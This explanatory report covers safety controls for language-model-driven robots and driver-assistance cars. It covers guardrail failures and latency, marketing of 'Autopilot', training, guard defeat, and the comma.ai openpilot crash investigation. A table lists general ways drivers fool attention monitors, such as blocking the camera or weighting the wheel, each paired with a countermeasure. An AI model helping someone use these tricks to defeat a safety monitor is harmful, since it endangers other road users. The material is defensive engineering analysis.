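### Misperceived scenes

Two models in the tests by Sun and colleagues described the baby doll as "a white bag-like object" or a bag of food. No rule about children would have helped, because neither model had recognized anything the rule applied to.

RoboGuard has the same dependence, which Ravichandran and colleagues list as a limitation. In the exit example, the constraint exists only if the map contains a person. Suppose RoboGuard fails 2.3% of the time with a correct map, but the robot's camera misses the person 10% of the time, and every miss lets the plan through. The overall failure rate is then about 12%, mostly because of the camera.

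The errors may also affect some groups more than others. Hundt and colleagues cite earlier research in which a robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as human less often than images of people of other races. If a robot used such an algorithm, a rule that takes effect only when it detects a person would protect Black people less than others.

A robot should never stop in front of an exit, whether or not it has detected anyone. This rule limits the robot very little and doesn't depend on detecting people. Designers should look for other rules that begin with "if someone is there" where they can drop the condition.

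### Delay

Careful checking takes time. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports how much time several guardrails add to a safe task, leaving out the planner's own time:

| Guardrail | How it decides | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules only | Practically none |
| Llama Guard and EMBGuard | One call to a specially trained model per check | 0.12 to 0.60 seconds |
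| RoboGuard | A language model writes constraints for each scene | 7.59 seconds |
| MADRA | Several models debate the order | 9.72 seconds |
| RoboSafe | A language model reasons about every low-level action | 22.81 seconds |

Most people would accept an eight-second wait before a robot sets off to fetch something, but a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers more than 12 meters in that time, and almost a meter in 0.6 seconds. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that the time a robot spends diagnosing a danger may cause the collision the diagnosis was supposed to prevent.

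Smaller models are faster, but Jindal and colleagues found that they generally score lower on safety. Even the large models had poor timing. When they had to pick the last moment in a video at which someone could have prevented an injury, the most accurate one was off by an average of 0.75 seconds, not counting the time it needed to compute the answer.

A slow, thorough guardrail should check the order before the robot moves, and simple rules and dedicated sensors should handle anything that must happen within a fraction of a second.

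### Why a learned filter earns no safety credit

When engineers rely on a safety function, such as the monitored stop of an industrial arm, they have to show that it meets an integrity level, a graded measure of how reliably it must work. For a conventional function, they can inspect the logic and calculate the chance of failure from data on the parts. Neither method works for a language model, because nobody can read its logic and its mistakes don't come from worn parts. A second copy of the model as a backup helps little, because both copies tend to make the same mistake.

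Testing alone can't fill the gap. To be 95% confident that a filter misses fewer than one harmful order in a million, a maker would have to test it on about 3 million harmful orders without a miss, all typical of what users will ask. RoboGuard was tested on 210 per type of attack and missed a few. The maker would also have to repeat the tests after any update to the model.

Google DeepMind does not claim this kind of reliability for its own models. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the company's reasoning model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. But the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system." The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using the robotics models for safety-critical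 work, including anywhere that safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A customer who relied on the model to keep a humanoid from hitting people would seem to break that condition.

Nobody can yet certify the learned step that turns "do not harm people" into a constraint for a particular room. Temporal logic is not the obstacle to certification. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) cites work that used a variant of it in industrial controllers, consistently with an international functional safety standard.

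*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes an established way for robot engineers to use a capable controller that they cannot certify. They pair it with a verified controller, which takes over whenever the robot is about to leave its safe limits. In a robot that takes spoken orders, the verified controller should enforce the limits on speed, force and area, and no sentence from a user or a model should be able to change them. A guardrail that refuses harmful orders then reduces how often the verified controller has to take over.

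Designers should move rules from the guardrail to the verified controller whenever they can. For example, they can make the area in front of the exit a fixed no-stopping zone, and have the arm weigh its load instead of telling a model what the arm may lift.

Physical limits on a robot's movement cannot prevent some harms. A robot can place a bottle of medicine beside a baby slowly, gently and within every limit on force. Poisoning was the hardest category for the vision-language models that Chang and colleagues tested, which refused only 7% of those orders and caused harm in 61% of trials. For such harms, the guardrail may be the only control inside the robot, and it is not yet good enough to rely on. Until it is, households with small children would be safer keeping medicines in a cabinet that the robot cannot open.

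## Instructions, training, product names and supervision

Keeping medicines in a cabinet that the robot cannot open works only if the family remembers to shut the cabinet. This is a procedural control, meaning one that people carry out. Procedures come last in the three-step method, but no organization that makes or runs robots can do without them. The table lists the main ones in the order in which an organization would set them up:

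| Control | Who carries it out | What it can achieve | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intended use | Maker | Settles what counts as misuse | Customers ask about uses it neither allows nor excludes |
| Name and advertising | Maker and dealers | Keeps buyers from expecting too much | New owners describe abilities the product lacks |
| Instructions and warnings | Maker writes them, user reads them | Corrects honest mistakes | People who have read them still make the mistake |
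| Training and authorization | Employer, or the maker for a private car | Teaches skills and limits who may operate the system | Untrained people have logins |
| Site rules and supervision | Company that runs the site | Keeps people out of reach | Staff break the rule when work is behind |
| Terms of sale | Maker | Gives the maker grounds to cut off a buyer | The maker learns of a forbidden use from the news |
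| Response to reported misuse | Maker and site | Prevents the next accident | The same report comes in twice |

### What the product is for

A statement of intended use should name the tasks, places, loads, attachments and people that the maker designed for. "For use in the home" is too vague. In 2015, a robot vacuum in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* (Smart, Grimm and Hartzog, 2021) suggests that the designers may not have thought about people sleeping on floor mats, which is more common in Asia than in Europe or the Americas. The designers would have had a better chance of thinking of it if they had been required to write down who would be in the room and where.

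Smart and colleagues distinguish the developers of a technology, the companies that build an application from it, and the end users. The developers have to tell the companies what the system cannot do, the companies have to tell the users, and the users have to tell both what they want it for. Before deciding where to put its cordon, for example, the mall in Linyi needed to know that the robots could not stop mid-kick.

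### What a name does to drivers' expectations

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) analyzed a telephone survey of 2,005 drivers, each of whom answered questions about two of five Level 2 systems, chosen at random. For every behavior in the survey, drivers were most likely to think it safe when the system was called Autopilot. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names.

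About 800 people answered for each name, so chance can't explain a 15-point gap. But drivers may have been reacting to what they had heard about Teslas as well as to the name. In another survey, 40% of 1,003 US drivers expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion*.

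An experiment with invented names avoids the influence of a real product's reputation. In the AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), researchers trained 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from material that emphasized the system's capabilities and convenience. The other half learned about "DriveAssist" from material that emphasized its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both groups then drove the same car, a Cadillac with Super Cruise, for about 31 miles on a highway.

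Neither version contained anything false or left out important safety information. Both included an explicit warning that the system could not respond to certain hazards, such as a construction worker standing in the road, but the AutonoDrive group was significantly more likely to believe that it could. That group also kept their hands off the wheel and feet away from the pedals for longer. When the system unexpectedly handed back control, they were more likely to take five seconds or more to respond. A car at 60 mph travels 440 feet in five seconds. Many of the differences in belief persisted after the drive, and some grew.

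The experiment changed the name and the emphasis together, so it can't show the effect of the name alone. Advertising and design probably matter at least as much. "Super Cruise" misled fewer people than "Autopilot" in the telephone survey. But among regular users of such systems, Super Cruise drivers were the most likely to say that something unsafe in ordinary driving became safe with the system on. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* points to commercials in which drivers pat their laps and clap along to a song, but adds that differences between the owners may have contributed.

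A maker can test a product name before launch by showing it to one group of people and a plainer name to another, then asking both groups what the car can do. If the proposed name leads to more wrong answers about whether the car can handle stopped vehicles or whether the driver can sleep, the maker should drop it.

### What the law says about names

California can suspend a carmaker's licenses for misleading advertising. Starting in May 2021, Tesla's website described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat." The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, as it announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). NHTSA has also criticized the term "Autopilot." A judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days.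 The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the dealer suspension.

Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept both licenses, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)." heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling. The threat of suspension got Tesla to change its marketing, but more than four years after the advertisements began.

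In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) lets ministers reserve words for vehicles that the government has approved as self-driving, an idea that respondents to CCAV's public consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2025), strongly supported. From January 7, 2027, businesses commit a crime if they use any of eight terms, including "driverless," "autonomous" and "self-driving," to market other vehicles to drivers. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) explains that names for single features, such as "autonomous emergency braking," remain legal if they don't suggest that the car drives itself.

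The Act also makes it an offense to market an unapproved car in a way that is likely to confuse drivers about whether it can drive itself safely and legally. Both offenses carry up to two years in prison, and directors are also guilty if they consented or were negligent. "Autopilot" is not among the eight terms, so prosecutors would have to show that its use was likely to confuse drivers. "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" contains a reserved term, so Tesla apparently could not use it to sell Level 2 cars in Britain, even though California accepted it.

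China regulates how carmakers name, market and demonstrate driver assistance. A February 2025 guideline forbids names and marketing that imply a Level 2 system can be used as a self-driving one. That April, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising driver assistance as "smart driving" or "autonomous driving," according to Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025). Sixth Tone reported that regulators also wanted abbreviations such as NOA, for navigation-assisted driving, explained in Chinese. In October 2026, four departments published a draft notice that would bar carmakers from demonstrating functions in scenes that break traffic law, according to the Chinese business site 每经网. Days later, the departments gave more than 30 carmakers the same message in person (Global Times' *Four Chinese authorities urge over 30 major automakers to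 strengthen testing* (2026)).

A list of forbidden words is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to read the advertisement, but it would not cover an advertisement showing drivers clapping along to a song. Rules about the overall impression an advertisement gives can cover this, but they lead to disputes over what confuses whom. It is too early to tell whether any of these laws will reduce crashes.

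### Warnings and training

Tesla told drivers in its manual to keep their hands on the wheel while Autopilot steered, but IIHS's David Harkey pointed out in Insurance Journal (2019) that this message had not reached everyone. People who do see a warning may still not know what to do. Smart and colleagues prefer specific warnings to broad disclaimers, which don't guide users accurately. For example, "Stay alert at all times" gives a Mach-E driver less to act on than "above 65 mph, cruise control will not slow for a stopped car."

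Training can go further because people can practice and ask questions. However, the National Academies' *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education and Outreach* (2025), a review of 44 studies, found that researchers mostly taught drivers how the systems work. Training covered this in 81% of cases, the conditions for using the system in 29%, and the driver's responsibilities in 28%. None of the studies looked at professional drivers. In one study, all three groups trusted adaptive cruise control more after training and were more willing to use it, which is a concern if the maker is trying to prevent overreliance.

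China is about to try training drivers on a very large scale. A mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, which 70% of new passenger cars there already have, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). 徐 (2026) writes in the overseas edition of *People's Daily* that drivers will have to read the instructions and complete training before using the system, and periodically confirm that they still understand it. If confirming means tapping "I agree," it will achieve little. Asking drivers a question they can get wrong, such as what the car will do about a truck stopped in its lane, would test whether they had learned anything.

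The AAA Foundation experiment is the best evidence here that information changes behavior, because a difference in emphasis changed how people operated the car. But it covered a single drive with a researcher in the passenger seat. Drivers were likely to remember what they had just learned, and they weren't rushed or distracted by their phones. The surveys of owners suggest that warnings lose their effect over time or never register. A manufacturer should therefore not count on a warning to prevent misuse that the car could detect or block.

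Some misuses leave little choice but to rely on training. A software update can't add a driver camera to an older car, and a car may not detect that a bicycle rack is blocking its rear sensor. Staff have to practise freeing a colleague from under a robot arm after the power has gone off. This training should be short, practical and frequent. A warehouse that replaces half its staff each year and trains everyone only in January could have up to half its workforce untrained by December. Requiring a current training record to log in prevents this.

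### When a robot arm changes jobs

Suppose that a factory has a collaborative arm that packs cartons with a padded gripper. The production manager wants it to load metal brackets into a fixture, using a gripper with two steel fingers. The arm's maker cannot assess the new job because it has never seen it. If the factory's own engineers make the change, they take over the work of the company that installed the robot, including the risk assessment and the force measurements. They might proceed as follows:

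1. The production manager takes the arm out of service and cancels the old approval.
2. An engineer writes down the new intended use, including the part, the gripper, the total weight and where everyone will stand.
3. The engineer and the people who will work beside the arm list the likely misuses, such as reaching in to straighten a bracket or running the old program with the new gripper.
4. The engineer recalculates the safe speeds and stopping distances, then measures force and pressure wherever the arm could hit or trap someone.
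5. The engineer tests every stop and checks that the gripper holds the bracket when the power fails.
6. The engineer enters the new limits as safety functions, protects them with a password and removes the old program.
7. The supervisor trains the operators and authorizes them for the new job only.

In the fourth step, an engineer who checks only the weight of the new load could speed up an arm that needs to slow down. The new gripper and bracket together weigh 3 kg, compared with 5 kg for the old load. By the formula used earlier for a blow to the chest, this raises the safe speed slightly, from 0.49 to 0.50 m/s. But if a corner of the bracket touches only half a square centimeter of skin, the pressure limit allows 120 N instead of 280 N, and the safe speed falls to 0.22 m/s. If the arm could trap someone against the fixture, the safe speed falls to 0.09 m/s. Rounding the corner or covering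 it with a rubber guard might restore most of the speed.

The engineer should sign the measurements, a safety specialist who did not do the work should sign the assessment, and the production manager should sign to accept the remaining risk and the slower pace. A card on the arm should then show the approved gripper, part, weight and speed, so that anyone who sees a different gripper knows the approval no longer applies.

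### Supervision

A site rule should be easy to see and check. "Keep a safe distance" left the museum staff in Xiangyang to judge the distance, while a line on the floor would have marked it. During a show, one person should hold the stop button and have no other job, because someone who is also hosting the event will be looking at the audience.

However, supervisors see very little of what happens. If a worker crosses the line for one minute in each eight-hour shift, a supervisor who visits for ten minutes at a random time has about a 2% chance of seeing it. The robot's record of protective stops is a better guide. A sudden fall in the number of stops is also a reason to visit, because workers may have found a way around the sensor.

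### Terms of sale and the pledge against weapons

Makers can also try to govern what buyers do. Executives of Boston Dynamics, ANYbotics and Clearpath Robotics described vetting their customers, according to Robitzki, in *Robotics Executives*. Boston Dynamics' chief executive at the time, Robert Playter, said that the company could repossess a leased robot if the customer used it for violence. What a maker can enforce depends largely on the contract:

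| Contract | What the maker can do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Cancel the warranty, refuse parts and updates, or sue | The robot still works, and a secondhand buyer may have agreed to nothing |
| Lease | End the lease and take the robot back | The maker has to find out, and has to be able to reach the robot |
| Service contract | Stop support or remote access | The robot may work offline |

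Remote shutdown is the fastest of these remedies, but a robot shut down halfway through a task may stop in a doorway or drop what it is holding. The maker should let the robot finish the task safely and then block it from restarting.

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They pledged not to weaponize their mobile robots or help others do so, and to review customers' intended uses when possible. They also promised to explore technical features that would reduce the risk of weaponization. The companies did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defense and law enforcement.

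The pledge gives salespeople a reason to turn down an order and the public a commitment to hold the companies to. But it created no inspector or penalty, and it binds only the companies that signed. Their customers promised nothing, so each company has to write the ban into its contracts. Even then, a buyer who owns a robot outright and mounts a gun on it can probably keep using it until a court or the police step in.

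### When somebody reports misuse

None of these remedies works until the maker hears about the misuse. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks late, from an owners' forum. A carmaker that relied on forums would struggle to comply with Chinese rules from February 2025. These require carmakers to report a crash involving Level 2 assistance within 48 hours, or 24 if it hurt someone, according to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*.

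The rules also require regular reports on how long and how far people drove with the system on, and how often the car activated its risk-mitigation function, which stops the car when a driver ignores its warnings. Regulators can use these reports to calculate a rate of serious inattention, which they could not do from the sleeping-driver videos. CMS notes that the rules set no penalties of their own, so enforcement depends on general law.

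When a worker misuses a machine, the supervisor should first find out why it made sense to the worker. Someone who reaches under a moving robot arm because a restart takes four minutes will probably do it again after a reprimand, but a faster restart would remove the reason for doing it.

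## Keeping controls from being defeated or removed

People defeat a control when they disable it, remove it or feed it false signals so that the system runs without its protection. Most do this because the control slows their work, goes off when nothing is wrong or blocks a job that their employer expects them to do. For example, a worker who has to wait four minutes for every restart may eventually find a way to keep the robot running with its gate open.

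A control meant to stop drunk driving can give sober drivers a reason to defeat it if it malfunctions. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition about one model of the breathalyzers that convicted drunk drivers must use. The petitioner alleges that the device can fail to register breath samples during retests on the road, which distracts drivers, and can drain the battery until the car won't start. These allegations are unproven.

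The best-known figures on defeated guards come from *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006), a survey by Germany's statutory accident insurers. It found that people had defeated about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, some permanently and some only for certain jobs. The insurers estimated that this played a part in about a quarter of accidents at machines. The 37% rate is too high to blame on a few reckless workers, although the survey is 20 years old, relied on questionnaires and did not measure how often people defeat the guards on today's robots.

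### Assessing the incentive to defeat a guard

ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, requires designers to consider why somebody would want to defeat an interlock. An annex offers a form on which the designer lists the tasks people perform on the machine and checks whether each task can be done in some operating mode with the guard working. The designer then marks what a person would gain by defeating the guard, such as time, a better view or less effort.

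One example is a fenced cell in which a large robot loads metal blanks into a press. In automatic mode, the gate must be closed, and opening it cuts the power. In manual mode, a technician inside the fence moves the robot slowly while holding a three-position switch.

| Task | How often | Does a mode allow it? | What the guard costs | Incentive to defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run production | All shift | Yes, automatic | Nothing | None |
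| Clear a jammed blank | 10 times a shift | Yes, with the power off | A four-minute restart each time | High |
| Teach the robot a new position | Once a week | Yes, manual | A little time | Low |
| Watch the gripper closely to see why blanks slip | Twice a week | No, because blanks slip only at full speed | The technician cannot do the task | High |

The jams take up 40 minutes of an eight-hour shift, so a production target that ignores them gives workers a strong reason to defeat the gate. A button outside the fence could make the robot finish its movement, park and stand still while a safety function monitors it. The gate would then unlock, and the worker would carry a personal key in and back out. If the restart takes 30 seconds, the jams would take up five minutes a shift instead of 40.

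No existing mode suits the technician who has to watch the gripper, so the robot needs an observation mode that repeats only the picking movement at full speed. The technician would watch through a fixed clear screen near the gripper, with the gate still shut, and the robot would stop when the technician released a switch. A camera that replays the movement slowly might be a cheaper alternative.

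If people still have an incentive to defeat the interlock, the designer makes it harder to do so. ISO 14119's measures include mounting the switch out of reach, fastening it with screws that ordinary tools can't remove, and using a coded switch that responds only to its own counterpart on the gate. If there are more than a thousand possible codes, a spare counterpart from another machine will rarely work.

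The controller can also check whether its data make sense. If it counts ten jams in a shift but no gate openings, somebody has probably defeated the gate switch.

### Deceiving a car's driver monitor

Drivers have similar motives. An alarm that goes off while their hands are on the wheel is annoying, and some also want to read or sleep. Because a monitor measures only proxies for attention, a driver can supply the proxy without the attention:

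| What the car measures | How people deceive it, in general terms | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Twist on the steering wheel | An object imitates the force of a hand | Check whether the force varies as a hand's does, and add a camera |
| Direction of the face and eyes | Something blocks the camera | Treat a blocked camera as inattention |
| Open eyes | An image or eyewear imitates them | Look for blinks and for eye movements that fit the traffic |
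| A person in the driver's seat | A fastened belt or a weight stands in for the person | Require the seat, belt, door and camera to agree |
| The monitor's own output | Altered software or wiring always reports attention | Run only signed software and check the connection |

A second sensor protects less against deliberate deception than against chance errors, because a driver who wants to sleep will try to fool both sensors. It helps mainly because many people will decide that fooling two sensors is more trouble than it is worth.

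Covering the camera is the easiest way to defeat driver monitoring, so the car should treat a blocked camera as inattention. Fortune (2024) reported that NHTSA told Tesla in 2024 it would examine whether the company's warnings were adequate, especially with the camera covered. Because the camera may be blocked by accident, the car should ask for hands on the wheel before it returns control to the driver, as it should when the driver wears dark glasses.

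A maker can protect the monitor's code by attaching a cryptographic signature to each version and having a chip in the car block any code whose signature does not match. This does not prevent a driver from using an object to imitate a hand on the wheel, because the approved software still relies on whatever its sensors measure. To detect this, the maker needs logs of blocked cameras, implausible steering forces and software versions. The NTSB lists the lack of federal data-recording requirements among the safety issues in the BlueCruise crashes.

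Regulators can also act against sellers. In June 2018, NHTSA ordered the company behind the Autopilot Buddy to stop selling it in the United States. The device attached to a Tesla's steering wheel and silenced the reminders to hold the wheel. The order was sensible because a product made to silence a safety reminder has little legitimate use. But an order to one seller does not remove devices already in people's cars or stop people from making their own, so the car still has to detect them.

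### comma.ai: automation that owners add themselves

Comma.ai, a small company in San Diego, sells a $999 device that owners mount on the windshield and wire into the car's control network. Its open-source software, openpilot, then steers the car and, on some car models, controls the speed. The company's *Supported Cars* list has 332 entries.

By using a different system to steer, an owner can get around a carmaker's control without tampering with it. According to *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes* (Castillo, 2026), many owners of early Rivians use openpilot for hands-off driving on roads where Rivian's own system won't engage. Rivian's restriction still works on its own system, but it doesn't apply to openpilot.

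NHTSA anticipated this kind of problem in October 2016. Before comma had begun selling its first device, the agency wrote that there was "a high likelihood" that some drivers would use it beyond its intended purpose. According to The Robot Report, the company faced fines of $21,000 a day if it did not answer by November 10. Reuters' *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016) reported that comma dropped the product instead. About a month later, the company published the software and an early hardware design for anyone to use, and later returned to selling devices.

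On September 21, 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26007, of comma's last three devices and openpilot. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the evaluation covers an estimated 30,000 devices. In the five crashes, cars hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people, and four injured 11 others. NHTSA has confirmed that the system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes," so it is unclear whether it was driving in all five. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* reports that the agency will also examine the safeguards on these cars.

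Public accounts give some detail on three of the crashes:

- In September 2025, a Honda Accord in Missouri hit a vehicle ahead at about 82 mph, causing serious injuries. Honda, citing a police report and a lawsuit, reported that the driver had set the cruise control to 80 mph and fallen asleep.
- In February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, hit an empty police car that was standing in the left lane with its lights flashing. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died.
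- In July 2026, a Toyota Corolla near Mona, Utah, hit a stopped sedan at about 56 mph.

The Missouri and Utah details come from *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (杜咏芳, 2026), an article in a Chinese car-trade publication. 杜 also asks why, if the Missouri driver was asleep, the monitoring did not stop the car from continuing at high speed. The answer may depend on the car as well as the monitor. On some models openpilot only steers, while the factory cruise control handles the speed. In those cars the device may be able only to warn the driver or stop steering, and stopping steering at 80 mph with nobody awake is dangerous.

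Anyone can copy openpilot's code and publish a modified version, known as a fork. In the Louisiana case, Comma reported that the Toyota's device appeared to be running third-party software. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, identifies that software as a fork called FrogPilot. This doesn't show that FrogPilot's changes caused the crash. Comma warns that stationary vehicles in the lane may impair openpilot's cruise control, and that openpilot limits how hard it can brake.

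The braking limit is a safety control because it prevents a software error from causing hard braking, but it also means the car has to detect a stopped vehicle early. At 3.5 m/s², a typical deceleration limit for adaptive cruise control, a car needs about 90 meters to stop from 56 mph and 190 meters from 82 mph. Full braking at 8 m/s² would take about 40 and 85 meters. If the car detects the vehicle too late to stop within the limit, a driver who is awake and watching has to brake harder.

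The mileage comma advertises and five crash reports are not enough to show whether openpilot makes driving safer. Comma advertises more than 400 million miles of use. Three deaths in that distance would be 0.75 per 100 million miles, compared with a US average of a little over one. But the comparison is unfair to ordinary drivers if people use openpilot mostly on highways, where deaths per mile are lower. Comma may also not hear of every crash.

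### The company's position

Comma says the driver remains responsible. The first principle in its blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* is that "the driver must always be paying attention." The second is that the driver must be able to retake control immediately, and the third is that the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. The post describes a camera that monitors the driver and a detector for hands on the wheel, and Comma tells developers not to disable or loosen the monitoring.

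Comma's advertising, however, promises software that "can drive for hours without intervention," a line NHTSA quotes. Driving for hours without intervening teaches people to stop watching. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that urging drivers to pay attention will not be enough, because someone who has tuned out can take tens of seconds to regain awareness of the road. Comma had not answered TechCrunch's request for comment when the investigation became public.

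Comma also requires forks to keep the driver monitoring and the checks on extreme steering and braking commands, and a fork that changes certain safety code must pass comma's tests. At least one large fork, sunnypilot, has adopted the policy. Its *Prohibited Safety Modifications* forbids weaker monitoring and any change that keeps the system accelerating or braking by itself after the driver presses the brake pedal. Violators face a ban from both organizations' channels. But a ban doesn't stop a device that drives without a connection, and the people most likely to remove the monitoring may care least about access to a server.

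### Who owes the control when the product is a kit

杜 suggests that a fork's developer may be responsible if the fault lies in code the fork added, and that comma may be responsible if it lies in code the fork inherited. That is a reasonable way to assign blame after a crash, but preventing the next one requires a different rule, which places the duty on whoever can build in the control so that the next person cannot easily remove it.

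| Who | What they can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Carmaker | Make the car reject steering commands from unknown devices | May also lock out independent repairers |
| Seller of the device | Build the monitor into hardware that forks cannot change | Does not reach people who build their own device |
| Developer of a fork | Keep the monitor, run the safety tests and publish the results | May be a volunteer with no money for testing |
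| Owner | Leave the monitor on | Is often the person with the motive to remove it |

Under this rule, most of the duty falls on comma, because it sells the hardware, chooses what that hardware will run and advertises the result. According to its blog post, comma already protects one of its principles, the driver's ability to retake control, with a separate chip between the device and the car, while the monitoring is part of the main software. A fork can therefore weaken the monitoring without changing the chip. Comma could have the chip pass on steering commands only while it receives a valid signal from a protected monitor, and leave the rest of the software open.

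Comma could lock the monitor and still publish its code, so that anyone could inspect it and propose changes, but sign only the versions that pass its tests. Others could build hardware without the lock, as the 2016 release allowed, but that takes far more effort than a 15-minute installation. Some developers would object that a locked monitor is not open source, and comma would give up some of the freedom that attracted its developers. That is justified for a product that steers a car among people who never agreed to the experiment.

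The device should also record which software is running and whether the monitor is on, because investigators now have to reconstruct this for each crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* notes that many manufacturers collect usage data for their own development, and asks NHTSA to clarify the reporting duties of those with the technical means to receive crash data. The same reasoning applies to comma, whose devices upload some driving data by default, although users can turn this off.

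A volunteer who publishes robot code and sells nothing has less control over its use, but can at least say what the code needs to be safe. *Open Source Safety Consortium*, a post on a forum for robot developers, describes a project to publish hazard analyses, tests, assumptions and known gaps alongside open-source components. Its first example is a protective stop, which nobody has yet certified. A company that builds a robot from these components would know which changes invalidate the safety evidence. It would still be responsible for the finished robot's controls, because only it knows where the robot will work and what it will carry.

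### Repair, research and owners' rights

A lock that stops careless owners from tampering with a control can also stop competent mechanics from repairing it. If a car accepts a new driver-monitoring camera only after the maker's dealer approves it, an owner may wait weeks for a simple repair or drive without a working camera. Locks also hinder research. Outsiders can read openpilot's monitoring code, whereas an investigation of fatal crashes revealed the weakness in BlueCruise's timer.

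US copyright rules recognize some of these interests. Exemptions adopted in 2015 let people get around software locks on their own cars to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify them, and allow good-faith security research. Federal safety law forbids manufacturers, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling equipment that a federal safety standard requires, but the ban does not cover owners working on their own cars. The ban also does not protect driver monitoring, because no federal standard requires it.

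Owners have a strong claim to repair what they bought and to know what it records. Their claim to run it without a safety control is much weaker, because other road users bear part of the risk. The fairest arrangement lets an owner remove the automation together with its control, but never the control alone. A car whose driver monitor is missing or altered should disable automated steering but otherwise drive normally, so the owner loses only a convenience.

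This arrangement also means the maker needs to lock only the monitor, the physical limits and the link between them, not the displays, the route planning or most of the rest. Independent repairers should be able to buy a replacement camera and run the test that puts it into service. Researchers should be able to read the protected code and run altered versions on a closed track, while the car records that it is in test mode.

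Some owners will have a good reason to alter the driver-attention monitor, for example because its camera keeps registering their open eyes as closed. The maker should give them another approved way to show attention, such as keeping their hands on the wheel, before they look for an unapproved one.

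## Writing the control as a requirement

If a carmaker lets some drivers show they are paying attention by holding the wheel, it must also decide how long they may let go, what the car does if they exceed that limit, and who can change the setting. Engineers write these decisions as requirements. A good requirement is precise enough that two people who test the same car separately will agree on whether it passes.

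### The eleven parts

A complete requirement for a control has eleven parts. The last column of the table gives an example of what can go wrong when a maker leaves a part out or chooses it badly.

| Part | What it states | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Who does what, and where | "Driver not watching" lumps phone readers with sleepers, who need a different alarm |
| Signal | What the system measures to detect the misuse | Steering torque can indicate a hand on the wheel but not attention |
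| Threshold | The value that counts as misuse, and the value that clears it | A glance of 0.2 seconds cleared BlueCruise's timer |
| Time allowed | The longest delay before each response | A car at 70 mph covers 103 feet in each extra second |
| Response | What the system does, and in what order | A humanoid that cuts its power may fall on a child |
| Default | The setting at delivery and at each start | Drivers could use BlueCruise with emergency braking off |
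| Override | Who can cancel the response, and how | The driver in Katy pressed the accelerator to the floor |
| Sensor failure | What the system does when it cannot measure | Dark glasses hide the eyes of a hands-free driver |
| Resistance to defeat | Which tricks the system must detect or withstand | An object on the wheel imitates a hand |
| Integrity level | How reliably the parts and software must work | The control fails silently, and nobody notices until the accident |
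| Test | The procedure and the pass mark | A test with one long look away misses a flaw in counting short ones |

Each requirement should also have a number that links it to an entry in the list of misuses and to its test. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that ISO 26262 encourages this kind of tracing from requirements to tests. If the team later changes a threshold, it can use the link to find which tests to repeat.

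### From vague to testable

| Vague requirement | Repaired version |
|---|---|
| The system shall ensure that the driver stays attentive. | When the car is steering itself and the driver has looked away from the road for 3 seconds, the car shall sound an alarm within 0.5 seconds. |
| The robot shall not kick near children. | The robot shall not start a kick while its scanner detects anyone within 4.2 meters. |
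| Only trained staff shall use the vigorous dance. | The robot shall start the vigorous dance only after a login by someone who completed the training in the last 12 months. |

Nobody can test the first vague version, because attention is a state of mind. The 4.2 meters in the second row is the sum of three assumed distances: 1 meter for the leg's reach, 3 meters for how far a child can run during a one-second kick, and 0.2 meters for scanner error. The third repaired version moves the duty from the staff to the robot.

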